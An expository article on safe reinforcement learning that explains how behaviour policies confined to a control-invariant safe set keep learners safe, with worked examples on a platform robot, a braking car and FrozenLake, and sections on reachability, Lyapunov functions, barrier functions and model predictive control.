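# Building behaviour policies that stay within a safe set, from controllers or from safe data

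## What a behaviour policy on a safe set is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some errors do serious damage. For example, a program learning to fly a helicopter this way can destroy the helicopter before it has learned much. One response is to have a cautious policy (a rule for choosing actions) act and collect experience, which the learning program then uses to work out a better policy. The cautious policy is the behaviour policy. If it never leaves the states that count as safe, nothing dangerous happens while the program learns.

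### A robot beside a drop

Suppose a wheeled robot carries boxes along a loading platform with an open drop on one side. Three ten-square lanes run the length of the platform: an edge lane beside the drop, a middle lane, and a wall lane. The robot starts in the middle lane. Clutter slows it more the farther it is from the drop, so each square takes one second in the edge lane, two in the middle and three in the wall lane.

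The robot's position is the *state*. Its possible *actions* are to drive ahead one square, to shift one lane towards the drop, or to shift one lane away from it. A shift takes one second. The robot receives a *reward* after every action, a number that the designer chose to express the task. Here the reward is minus the number of seconds the move took. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state, and *stochastic* otherwise. Running the policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor below one, but the factor can stay at one for a run this short.

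The learner tries to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this using a *value function*, an estimate of the return still to come. The most important one here is the Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. From the start, driving straight down the middle lane returns −20, while shifting to the edge lane and driving down that returns −11, so a learner that knew both values would choose the edge. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns such values by moving Q(s, a) after each move a little closer to the reward just received plus the highest Q-value available in the next state.

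Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish three ways of supplying the experience in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In online learning, the robot drives with its latest policy, updates it, and drives again. Off-policy algorithms can also use moves that other policies made, usually stored in a buffer. In offline learning, the robot does not drive during training. The algorithm learns from a fixed log produced by a policy that may be unknown, and the new policy runs on the robot only after training ends.

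### Why exploration reaches unsafe states

An online learner finds out what an action does by taking it, so most algorithms add randomness. A common rule, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. With ε at 0.1 and three actions, a robot in the edge lane turns towards the drop by chance about once in thirty moves. Over ten moves there, the probability of going over is about 29 per cent. García and Fernández (2014) warn in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that such a rule may make helicopters crash constantly. They also note that, without prior knowledge, an agent that explores at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable, a problem that no choice of ε removes.

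The designer can subtract points for falling, say 100 per fall, but this has no effect on what the robot learns until it has fallen. Even then, the robot only weighs the penalty against the time a risky route saves. The edge lane saves nine seconds, so it remains the better choice as long as the chance of a fall there is below roughly 9 per cent. Raising the penalty lowers that threshold, but Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, note that there is no straightforward relation between a safety weight and the probability of staying safe. In the version they discuss, the learner earns a bonus for every step inside the safe region. A large bonus can produce a policy that is safe because it never does the job. For example, the robot might shuttle between the inner lanes and never deliver its box.

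Paternain and colleagues prefer an explicit limit. They call a policy (1−δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1−δ, the *whole* trajectory stays in the safe region. They replace this condition with an average over time steps, because a learner that does not know how the robot will respond to its actions cannot directly optimise for the original. The average can be high even when no trajectory is safe. For example, if a policy keeps the robot on the platform for the first 99 steps of every 100-step run and drives it off at the last, its average safety is 0.99 even though every run ends in a fall.

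Paternain and colleagues close this gap by tightening the average. For δ = 0.01 and 100 steps, they require an average safety probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.99. The chances of being unsafe at each step then sum to at most 0.01, so at least 99 runs in 100 are safe throughout. This guarantee holds for a policy that meets the limit, but it still allows up to one run in 100 to be unsafe. It also doesn't cover the policies the learner tries while learning, because the learner can estimate the safety probabilities only from experience.

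Lim, Jeong and Lee, in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (April 2026), observe that most safe reinforcement learning reduces or bounds visits to unsafe states without eliminating them. Even training a safety critic, a learned estimate of how dangerous an action is, requires examples of unsafe actions. Lim, Jeong and Lee instead ask that no trajectory produced during training contain an unsafe state.

### Safe set and support

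The *safe set* is the set of states that satisfy the stated safety condition at this moment. For the robot, it is every square of the platform. Whoever states the condition may want to leave a margin. In CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart must balance a pole, the run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, but Lim and colleagues count any tilt beyond 9 degrees as unsafe.

A system that is in the safe set now may be unable to stay there. A heavier robot that rolls towards the edge of the platform too fast to brake is still on the platform, but it will go over the edge. A policy can avoid such states by staying in a control-invariant set, a part of the safe set in which every state has an action that keeps the system in that part.

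A *behaviour policy* chooses the actions that generate a learner's experience. It may or may not be the policy that the learner is trying to improve. Its *support* has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Support over actions is the set of actions that the policy has a probability above zero of taking in a given state. Support over states is the set of states that the policy can reach from its starting points, which Levine and colleagues describe as the states with a visitation frequency above zero.

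The formula for the probability of a trajectory connects the two. It is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by two factors:

π(action | state) × T(next state | state, action)

Here T describes how the world responds. A trajectory is impossible exactly when at least one factor in the product is zero. A fall is therefore impossible only if the policy never chooses the move that causes it or the physics prevents it. The policy's designer controls only the π factors.

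Suppose the wheels slip one lane towards the drop in one move out of a hundred. A policy that always drives ahead in the middle and edge lanes looks harmless from its actions, but two slips can take it from the middle lane over the side, so the drop is in its support over states. If the wheels grip, a policy can include the instruction "in the edge lane, shift towards the drop" and do no damage, as long as it never enters the edge lane. Whether a policy is supported on a safe set therefore depends on the states it reaches with a particular machine from particular starting points, and a list of its actions alone cannot establish this.

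The claim is also all-or-nothing. A policy that goes over the edge once in a million runs still has the drop in its support, even though that record would look good in practice.

### Measuring how far two policies differ

A learner that is to improve on a behaviour policy without straying from it needs some measure of straying. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the learner's policy π and the behaviour policy b, in a given state, it is

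D(π ‖ b) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / b(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions that π can take. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on actions that are rare under b.

Suppose the wheels grip again, and in the middle lane b drives ahead with probability 0.8 and shifts to the edge lane with probability 0.2. If π takes each action with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), about 0.22. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.19, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If π always shifts to the edge lane, the divergence rises to ln 5, about 1.61.

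If b always drives ahead in the edge lane, any π that turns into the drop there with positive probability, however small, has infinite divergence from b, because the formula divides by zero. If b instead turns into the drop once in a thousand times, a π that does so half of the time has a divergence of only 2.76. Shifting from the middle lane to the edge lane is harmless, but if b does it one time in a hundred, a π that always does it has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.61. A penalty proportional to the divergence (a *KL penalty*) would therefore be larger for the useful shift than for turning into the drop half of the time.

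The KL penalty depends on how often the behaviour policy takes an action, and it rules an action out completely only if that frequency is exactly zero. A *support constraint* lets the improved policy take only actions the behaviour policy can take, whatever their frequency. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction and warns that terms that depend on the behaviour policy's probabilities can hold a learner to frequent but poor actions. A support constraint avoids this but needs a more accurate estimate of which actions the behaviour policy can take.

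### The proposal and its origins

The proposal is to collect experience only from a random policy that stays in the safe set, and then to improve on that policy. Lim and colleagues use the phrase "behavior policy supported on a safe set" in this sense, and in their account the policy need not be close to optimal. It does need to be stochastic. A robot that always drives straight down the wall lane is safe but teaches the learner nothing about the middle lane. A robot that wanders between lanes, turning away whenever it might go over, delivers boxes slowly but shows the learner the reward for each permitted move. The learner can then combine those moves into the −11 route, which the wandering policy rarely drives from end to end.

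A learner that has only safe experience, and that nothing ties to the behaviour policy, can be safe throughout training and still may learn a dangerous policy, because it never sees a fall and so has no evidence that falling is bad. Suppose that all Q-values start at zero. Each move the robot makes is penalised for the time it takes, so the values of those moves become negative, while the value of turning into the drop, which it never tries, stays at zero. That is now the highest value in the edge lane, and a learner free to choose any action will pick it. Lim and colleagues add a KL penalty to keep the learner close to the behaviour policy, and they give this overestimation of unseen actions as the reason.

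Lim and colleagues take the behaviour policy from one of two sources. An engineer may already have a controller that keeps the system within the safe set, and can add randomness to it or train a neural network to imitate it. Alternatively, the engineer can fit a policy to a *safe dataset*, which is logged experience that contains no unsafe states. The method assumes safe support, which Lim and colleagues say is trivial to secure in some environments and hard in others. They also acknowledge that a policy fitted to safe data may give some probability to states outside those data.

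The idea of staying inside a set is much older in control theory, where engineers design controllers that keep a system's trajectories within a region they have certified in advance. Lim and colleagues cite this property, called invariance, as their inspiration. Such methods usually prioritize stability and constraints and often don't account for long-term reward, which reinforcement learning could add.

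García and Fernández had combined the two earlier. Their algorithm starts from a safe but mediocre baseline policy, stores state–action pairs imitated from it, and adds small amounts of Gaussian noise to find improvements. They tested it on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and a business simulation. A state counts as known if it lies within a fixed distance of a stored one, and the stored policy counts as safe if, from any known state, it leads only to known states without damage. This condition is close to invariance, but exploration is looser because noise may carry the robot into unknown states, from which the baseline policy is supposed to bring it back. Without noise, the robot never falls but also never improves, while more noise leads to more discovery and more risk.

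Offline reinforcement learning also keeps the learner close to a behaviour policy, but for a statistical reason. To do better than its log, the new policy must act differently, and it then reaches states about which the log holds little or no information. Staying near the data limits this drift. Levine and colleagues illustrate the harm from drift with a learner that has the correct action for every state in its log and errs at a rate ε on states of that kind. The best possible bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε, because one mistake can carry it into unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If it could also get correct actions for the states it actually reaches, the bound would grow as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring constants.

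None of that makes the data safe. If the platform robot went over the edge in every tenth logged run, an offline learner could stay close to the logged behaviour, accurately estimate the values of the actions that lead to a fall, and still keep falling.

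## Choosing a safe set that can be kept

A car is heading for a stationary obstacle, and its driver can only coast or brake. The car counts as safe as long as it has not passed the obstacle's position. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses this problem to distinguish being safe now from being able to stay safe. Suppose that time runs in one-second steps, and that braking in one step lowers the speed in the next by at most 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second then needs at least 50 metres to stop (20 + 15 + 10 + 5). If it is 40 metres from the obstacle, it is in the safe set and will still be there after two seconds of full braking, but it will crash in the third second whatever the driver does.

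The distance the car needs also depends on the policy. A driver who never brakes at more than half strength needs 90 metres. Hao and colleagues define a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy is certain to stay safe. In this problem, full braking has the largest feasible set, which contains the feasible set of every other policy.

### Control-invariant sets and allowed actions

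Post(s, a) is the set of states that have a nonzero probability of following action a in state s. A set K of safe states is *control-invariant* if every state s in K has at least one action a for which Post(s, a) lies entirely in K. Every such action is an *allowed action* in s. Which actions are allowed depends on K as well as on the machine, because an action that keeps the machine in a large set may take it out of a smaller one.

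For the car, the states with at least the full stopping distance left before the obstacle form a control-invariant set. So do the states in which the car is stopped before the obstacle, but that set is much smaller.

If the number of states is finite, a short procedure finds the largest control-invariant set:

1. Let K₀ be the whole safe set.
2. Delete every state that has no action certain to lead back into the set. In symbols, Kₙ₊₁ contains the states s in Kₙ for which Post(s, a) lies in Kₙ for some a.
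3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

The set Kₙ contains the states from which a controller can guarantee safety for n more steps. The third pass therefore removes the state with the car at 40 metres. The procedure must stop because every pass except the last removes at least one state. The remaining set is control-invariant because every state in it has an allowed action.

It is also the largest such set. In any other control-invariant set C of safe states, each state has an action that leads only to states in C. No state in C can therefore be the first one the procedure deletes, so it deletes none of them. If the procedure deletes every state, no policy can guarantee safety from any starting point.

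The largest set gives a learner the most room, but it leaves no margin for error. On its boundary the car must brake at full strength, and if the brakes are even slightly weaker than assumed, it will crash. An engineer who doubts the assumed braking power can tighten the safety condition, for example by requiring the car to stay at least 5 metres from the obstacle, and run the same procedure with that condition.

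### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Real distances and speeds vary continuously, so a program can't go through the states one by one. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works with a function instead of a list. It begins with a margin ℓ(s) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the obstacle. Let Vₙ(s) be the lowest margin over the next n steps if the controller chooses the best actions and every disturbance turns out as badly as possible. Then V₀ = ℓ, and

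Vₙ₊₁(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ min Vₙ(s′) },

where the inner minimum runs over the states s′ in Post(s, a). If ℓ takes only the values 1 and −1, the states where Vₙ equals 1 are exactly the set Kₙ from the deletion procedure.

As the time step shrinks to zero, the update becomes a partial differential equation. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, describe the system by dx/dt = f(x, u, d), with control u and disturbance d, and solve

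∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) = 0

backwards in time from V = ℓ. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which the value changes as the system moves, so the maximum selects the control that is best for the margin. After each time step, Weekly and Bayen keep the smaller of the old and new values, so a doomed state cannot become safe again. The states where V ends at or below zero form the *backward reachable tube*, from which disturbances can force a failure within the time considered, whatever the controller does. From any state outside the tube, some control keeps the system safe for that time.

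Computers usually solve the equation on a grid. A grid with N points along each of n dimensions has Nⁿ cells, so the computation grows exponentially with n. Weekly and Bayen solved a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 points per dimension, about a million cells, in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. At the same speed per cell, six dimensions would take about 15 seconds. Ten dimensions would take more than five months, and storing the values alone would take about 3 petabytes.

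Faster hardware thus moves the limit by only a dimension or two. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that grid methods have handled at most six dimensions in practice, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) still names exponential growth in computation as the main obstacle to practical use. Neural networks can approximate V for much larger systems. Ganai and colleagues list one with 112 dimensions but warn that the approximation must be checked to see whether it preserves the guarantee. In the braking problem, Hao and colleagues' learned safety boundary followed the true one over most of the state space and deviated most where the learner had explored little.

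An engineer can also avoid computing the whole set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) starts from a small region that has a certified controller, and a backup policy that steers towards that region. A state belongs to the safe set if the backup policy, simulated from that state, reaches the region within a fixed time without passing through an unsafe state. The set is control-invariant because, after one step of the backup policy, the system is in a state from which the policy still reaches the region in time.

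For the car, the region could be "standing still" and the backup policy "brake fully". Each check requires one simulated run instead of a grid. Yun and colleagues use the method on a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They assume that the dynamics are known and free of randomness. The set may also be much smaller than the largest one. For example, if the backup policy brakes at half strength, the set excludes every car travelling at 20 metres per second with less than 90 metres left.

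### Why safety passes to other policies

Let K be a control-invariant set and b a behaviour policy that takes only allowed actions in K. Let π be any policy such that b(a|s) > 0 whenever π(a|s) > 0. Then a system that starts in K and follows π never leaves K.

The proof is by induction. The first state is in K by assumption. Suppose that the state at time t is in K. The action that π takes has positive probability under π, and so also under b, which means it is allowed. Every state that can follow an allowed action is in K, so the state at time t+1 is in K. The whole trajectory therefore stays in K, which contains only safe states. With continuous actions, the same argument holds with probability one.

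This argument doesn't depend on the reward or on how π was produced. The behaviour policy b can perform poorly, and π may always take an action that b takes once in a million times. The approach is attractive because an engineer secures safety once, for b, and the learner can then search freely within b's support.

The result also helps an engineer who has not computed K. If b cannot reach an unsafe state from its starting points, the states it can reach form a control-invariant set, because every action b takes in them leads to a state it can also reach. Knowing that b cannot reach an unsafe state is the hard part, and the proof relies on three conditions to establish it.

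The first is a correct model. Post(s, a) must include every state that can follow in the real system. If the platform robot's wheels can slip and the model omits this, driving ahead in the edge lane counts as allowed, and both policies may do it. If omitted transitions take the system out of K with probability at most ε per step, the probability of leaving K within H steps is at most Hε. The length of a time step matters too. Yun and colleagues' guarantee applies to a controller that holds each action fixed until its next measurement, and covers the time between measurements only if the controller updates its action often enough.

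The proof also requires the policy to give disallowed actions a probability of exactly zero. A neural network that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way gives every action a probability above zero, so its support includes disallowed actions. The total probability that a policy puts on these actions is its *leakage*. If the leakage is one in a thousand in every state, the policy will take at least one disallowed action in about 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs.

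Even a method designed around a safe behaviour policy can end up giving unsafe actions some probability. Lim and colleagues mix a small share of uniformly random action into the behaviour policy when they calculate the learner's targets, to keep the KL divergence finite. They point out that the mixture never acts in the environment, so the training data remain safe. But their formula for the final policy multiplies the mixture by a positive factor, so the final policy gives every action some probability, and the proof does not cover such a policy.

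Finally, the run must start inside K. A policy that is safe for a car starting at 50 metres and 20 metres per second gives no guarantee for one starting at 40 metres and the same speed. The guarantee is also lost if a gust of wind or a human operator moves the system out of K during the run.

### Crossing a frozen lake

FrozenLake is a small test problem from Gymnasium, a library of environments for reinforcement learning. A player crosses the ice from a start square to a goal, and the run ends early if the player falls into a hole. Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* page gives the standard 4×4 map as follows, with S for the start, F for ice, H for a hole and G for the goal:

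```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

The safe set is the twelve squares without a hole. The goal counts as a square where the player can stay, because the run ends there. We also assume that a move off the map leaves the player in place.

If the player never slips, every square has a move that avoids the holes, so the first pass deletes none of the twelve squares. The allowed actions are those that don't lead straight into a hole, and the player can reach the goal in six moves: down, down, right, right, down, right.

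By default, though, the ice is slippery. A move goes in the intended direction or either perpendicular direction, with probability one third each, and never in the opposite direction. So if one neighbour of a square is outside the set, the only allowed action there is to head directly away from that neighbour. If two or more are outside, no action is allowed and the procedure deletes the square.

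The first pass deletes the third square of the second row, which lies between two holes. The square below it then has a hole on its right and a deleted square above, so it goes in the second pass. The deletions spread from there. In the map below, each number is the pass that deletes the square, and a dot marks a square that survives:

```
.  .  .  .
5  H  1  H
4  3  2  H
H  4  5  .
```

The sixth pass deletes nothing, so the final set is the top row and the goal. Every square in the top row has a deleted square or a hole below it, so its only allowed action is "up". A player who keeps choosing "up" slides left and right along the top row until the run ends at Gymnasium's limit of 100 moves. The goal is in the set, but no sequence of allowed actions leads there from the start.

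Even the square to the left of the goal has to be removed from the safe set. A player there cannot fall into a hole on the next move, but can slip back to a square from which there is no certain way of avoiding the holes. Looking only one move ahead would miss this. Every square except the one between the two holes has a move that cannot end in a hole, but a player who always picks such a move can still end up on that square. Giving zero probability to moves that lead into holes, as Lim and colleagues do on this map, therefore guarantees safety only if the ice isn't slippery.

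### Certainty, high probability and expected cost

On the slippery lake, a player who must avoid any risk of falling cannot reach the goal. With unlimited moves, the best policy reaches it from the start with probability 14/17, or about 82 per cent. This figure comes from solving a set of equations in which the chance of success from each square is the average of the chances from the three squares where the player may land. With the best policy, the player falls only from the square between the two holes. The best move there is straight towards one of the holes, which ends in a fall one time in three, whereas moving up or down does so two times in three.

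A user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models, found that Q-learning learns this counterintuitive move, and reports a success rate of about 73 per cent. This is a single informal result, but it is plausible because a limit on moves cuts some careful runs short.

Many problems are worse than the lake in this respect. If a disturbance can be arbitrarily large, even if only rarely, as with the Gaussian noise engineers often assume, every action in a bounded safe set has some chance of leading out of it, so the first pass deletes everything. Hamilton–Jacobi methods avoid this by assuming a bound on the disturbance and planning for the worst case within it, which Ganai and colleagues say can be excessively conservative. The alternative is to tolerate some risk of leaving the set.

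The high-probability version requires (1−δ)-safety over the whole run. On the lake with unlimited moves, each percentage point of tolerated risk adds at most 14/3 percentage points to the chance of reaching the goal. If the player may fall in 1 per cent of runs, the best policy decides at random before each run whether to cross. It usually stays in the top row, and it reaches the goal in just under 5 per cent of runs. Crossing every time becomes acceptable only when the tolerance reaches about 18 per cent.

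For tasks with no fixed end, the tolerance needs a time horizon, because a constant chance of failure per step makes failure certain eventually. For learners that discount the future by a factor γ, Paternain and colleagues guarantee (1−δ)-safety up to time T by requiring a discounted average safety probability of at least 1 − γᵀ(1−γ)δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this average can fall short of 1 by about 4 in 100,000 for 100 steps and about 4 in a billion for 1,000. The requirement tightens quickly because discounting gives late failures almost no weight in the average.

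The expected-cost version, the most common in safe reinforcement learning, limits the average total cost of a run, such as the number of unsafe steps. On the lake, a run ends at the first fall, so the expected number of falls equals the probability of falling, and the two versions agree. They can differ when a run can continue after a violation. For example, an average limit of one unsafe step per run allows a policy that takes 100 unsafe steps in one run out of every 100 and none in the other 99.

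Hao and colleagues object that an expected cost does not show whether the current action is pushing the system towards a state it can't recover from. In their braking test, three of the four expected-cost methods failed to stop in time from at least one of 15 starting states. The fourth stopped in time from all 15, but its cost was on average 39 per cent above the optimum. The test is small, and Hao and colleagues have a rival method, but the failures are of the kind they predict.

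Tolerating risk also weakens the result about support. A behaviour policy that turns into the drop once in 10,000 moves may be safe enough, but a policy that turns into the drop every time is within its support. An engineer can recover part of the result by applying the tolerance to each action instead of to the behaviour policy. If every action that b can take in K has at most a probability ε of leading out of K, then any policy within the support of b leaves K within H steps with probability at most Hε. This bound is useful when ε is tiny and runs are short. It does not help on the lake, where every move from the square between the holes has at least a one-in-three chance of a fall.

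## Deriving the policy from a controller

An engineer who has a control-invariant set still needs a policy that takes only allowed actions, while one who has a good controller needs a set that the controller never leaves. Lim and colleagues name proportional–integral–derivative control, Lyapunov methods and model predictive control as classical ways of keeping a system inside a certified region. Finding that region takes most of the engineering work.

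### The braking car

A car is heading straight for a wall. It is d metres away, its speed is v metres per second, and it can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its speed falls continuously while it brakes, so it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop. From 20 m/s that is 40 metres, less than the 50 metres that the earlier car needed because its speed changed only once a second. As before, the largest control-invariant set consists of the states with at least the stopping distance left:

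d ≥ v²/10.

Suppose a controller chooses an acceleration a every 0.1 seconds and holds it until the next choice. The car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 11 metres from the wall. One step later,

v′ = 10 + 0.1a and d′ = 11 − 1 − 0.005a = 10 − 0.005a.

The acceleration is allowed if d′ ≥ v′²/10, that is, if

10 − 0.005a ≥ 10 + 0.2a + 0.001a².

This simplifies to a(0.205 + 0.001a) ≤ 0, which holds for every a between −205 and 0. The brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s², so the allowed accelerations run from −5 to 0 m/s². If the car coasts for one step, it uses up its spare metre and must then brake fully until it stops.

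Between the two choices, the car also has to stay in the set. The quantity d − v²/10 changes at the rate −v(1 + a/5), which is never positive when a is at least −5, so the quantity is lowest at the end of the step and checking it there is enough.

The range of allowed actions narrows quickly as the car approaches. At a speed of 10 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 4.8 m/s² when it is 12 metres away, but it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 10.5 metres and brake fully at 10 metres. A behaviour policy can spread its probability over the allowed range in any way.

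### Feedback control with a Lyapunov function

Proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control computes an action from the error, which is the difference between the current state and a target. The action is a weighted sum of the error itself, the error accumulated so far, and the error's rate of change. The weights are called gains.

Suppose the car should stop 5 metres from the wall, and let z = d − 5. A simple version without the accumulated term sets a = z − 2v and limits the result to 5 m/s² in either direction. We assume the car can reverse. These gains are well tuned by the usual standard, because without this limit a car that starts from rest settles at the target without overshooting.

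If the car starts 50 metres from the wall at 22 m/s, it needs 48.4 metres to stop, so it is still in the control-invariant set. But the formula gives 45 − 44 = 1, so the car speeds up. The controller reaches full braking about a third of a second later, when the car has 42.3 metres left and needs 44.8 to stop. It hits the wall at about 5 m/s. The controller was tuned without accounting for the limit on the brakes, and testing at lower speeds would not have revealed the problem.

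A *Lyapunov function* V can show where the controller is safe. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the controller runs. A *level set* contains all states where V is at most some number c. If V cannot increase anywhere in the level set, a system that starts there stays there.

For the car, we can use V = z² + v². While the controller is within its limits, V changes at the rate −4v², so it never increases. In the level set V ≤ c, the largest acceleration the formula can produce is √(5c), so the controller stays within its limits if c is at most 5. This gives a certified region that extends about 2.2 metres either side of the target. At the target, this region allows speeds up to about 2.2 m/s, whereas the braking set allows 7.1 m/s.

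Gentler gains don't necessarily help. With a = 0.04z − 0.4v and V = 0.04z² + v², if braking were the only limit, the level set could include speeds up to 11 m/s, but it would extend 56 metres either side of the target, and the wall is 5 metres beyond the target. To keep clear of the wall, c can be at most 1, which limits the speed to 1 m/s.

The same reasoning works for a controller that acts in steps. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) states that if V decreases after one step from every state in the level set except the target, no trajectory leaves the set and all of them approach the target. The engineer can therefore check single steps instead of whole trajectories. For mechanical systems, the total energy is often a good first guess for V.

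The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) supplies both the controller and V. It applies to a linear model, and it finds the gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared actions. The result is an action u = −Kx, where x is the error and K the matrix of gains, together with a matrix P for which V = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function. The level sets are ellipsoids. For a single action with limit u_max, the controller stays within the limit throughout the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ c if

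c · K P⁻¹ Kᵀ ≤ u_max².

Computers can find such sets efficiently. *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (2018) computes the largest invariant ellipsoid that fits inside flat-sided limits on the state, and *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) adds conditions that keep the actions within their limits too.

Real machines are rarely linear, and the linear model gets less accurate farther from the target, so the certified region has to shrink. In *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026) study a small two-wheeled balancing robot whose motors are limited to 2.2 volts. They derive a certified region from the nonlinear model but call it highly conservative. They then simulate the robot from many random starting states and count those from which it reaches the certified region without exceeding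 the voltage limit. Each successful run covers only its own starting state, so the larger region they obtain is an estimate.

PID control has the same difficulty. For linear systems, a standard formula gives the gains that make the system stable. *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the conditions for stabilizing gains are typically intractable for nonlinear systems such as a robot arm. The level set also has to include the accumulated error, which is an extra state variable.

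Even a stable controller can break a safety limit on its way to the target. In the flight-control simulations of *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), the original controller achieved its objective but exceeded the aircraft's pitch-rate limit. Lim and colleagues are therefore right to include PID control among the methods that keep a system in a certified region, but only when someone has worked out the region.

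### Control barrier functions

A Lyapunov level set belongs to one controller. A *control barrier function* instead gives a condition on actions that any controller can obey. Let h(s) be a function that is zero or positive exactly on the set to be kept. For a system that moves according to ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)u, where u is the action, the condition is

∇h · (f(s) + g(s)u) ≥ −γh(s).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. The constant γ determines how fast the system may approach the boundary. In the general theory, other increasing functions of h can replace γh.

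In a given state, everything in the inequality except u is known. The inequality is linear in u, so the permitted actions form a *half-space*. For example, if the actions are steering and braking, each combination of the two is a point in a plane, and the permitted combinations lie on one side of a straight line.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, choose an action from this half-space by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. In their program, safety is a strict requirement and the task is a preference. They report that robots have run controllers of this form 200 to 1,000 times a second.

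For the car, h = d − v²/10 and the condition becomes

a ≤ 5(γh/v − 1).

At a speed of 10 m/s and a distance of 11 metres, h is 1 and the limit is γ/2 − 5. If γ is 2 per second, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more, but if γ is 10 per second, it may coast. Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the set for any γ, so the car always has a permitted action.

This doesn't hold for every plausible h. If h is the distance d, its rate of change is −v, which doesn't depend on the acceleration, so the inequality permits either every action or none. A common fix is to include the speed in h. Ames and colleagues begin their study of cruise control with the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. For the wall, this gives h = d − 1.8v, and the condition on the boundary becomes a ≤ −v/1.8.

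At 10 m/s and 18 metres, the car must therefore brake at 5.6 m/s². It can't brake that hard, so the rule permits no action, even though the car could stop with 8 metres to spare. At 20 m/s and 36 metres, it would have to brake at 11.1 m/s², and in this case a crash is unavoidable. The rule works if the car never exceeds 9 m/s, because full braking then always satisfies the condition.

In Ames and colleagues' simulation, a controller based on the rule of thumb kept the required gap to the car in front but exceeded the intended limits on acceleration and braking. When they replaced h with a function that accounts for those limits, the car began braking earlier and met both requirements. For lane keeping, they applied the braking formula to sideways motion. A car that drifts at 1 m/s and can correct at 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity must have at least 17 centimetres left before the sideways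 limit.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls a function a "candidate" if nobody has checked it against the actuator limits. Kim argues that claiming a guarantee from a candidate amounts to assuming that a safe controller exists. Kim also finds that some published demonstrations model the robot as able to stop instantly, in which case a simple distance limit would be enough to prevent collisions with fixed obstacles.

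This criticism matters because checking h is the hard part. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to certify in advance a region where a permitted action always exists, for linear systems with flat-sided safety limits. Ames and colleagues leave the construction for general systems as an open problem.

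A valid barrier function can also have an unwanted effect on the controller it corrects. In the flight-control simulations, the barrier condition enforced the limits but, whenever it was active, changed how the aircraft responded. The original controller's guaranteed tolerance of modelling errors no longer applied.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) makes a plan before every action. The controller searches for a sequence of N actions with the lowest predicted cost, subject to limits on every predicted state and action. It then applies the first action, measures the new state and plans again.

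A car that plans only a short time ahead can reach a state where it can no longer avoid a crash. Suppose the car plans one second ahead, and the only condition is that it must not hit the wall within that second. At 10 m/s and 8 metres from the wall, the car has an acceptable plan, since full braking covers 7.5 metres in one second. But it needs 10 metres to stop, so two steps later no acceptable plan exists, even if the car has braked fully from the start.

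The remedy is to require every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a small set where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. For the car, the terminal set can be "standing still before the wall", and the controller there keeps the brakes on. If the model is exact, the program will then always find a plan, provided that it found one at the start:

1. Suppose there is an acceptable plan a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ with n actions, ending in the terminal set.
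2. The controller applies a₀, and the system moves to the first predicted state.
3. The remaining actions still lead to the terminal set. Adding one action of the terminal controller gives a plan of the original length that also ends there.

This property, called *recursive feasibility*, means that the states with an acceptable plan form a control-invariant set, which the engineer never has to compute explicitly. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves a version of it for linear systems with bounded disturbances.

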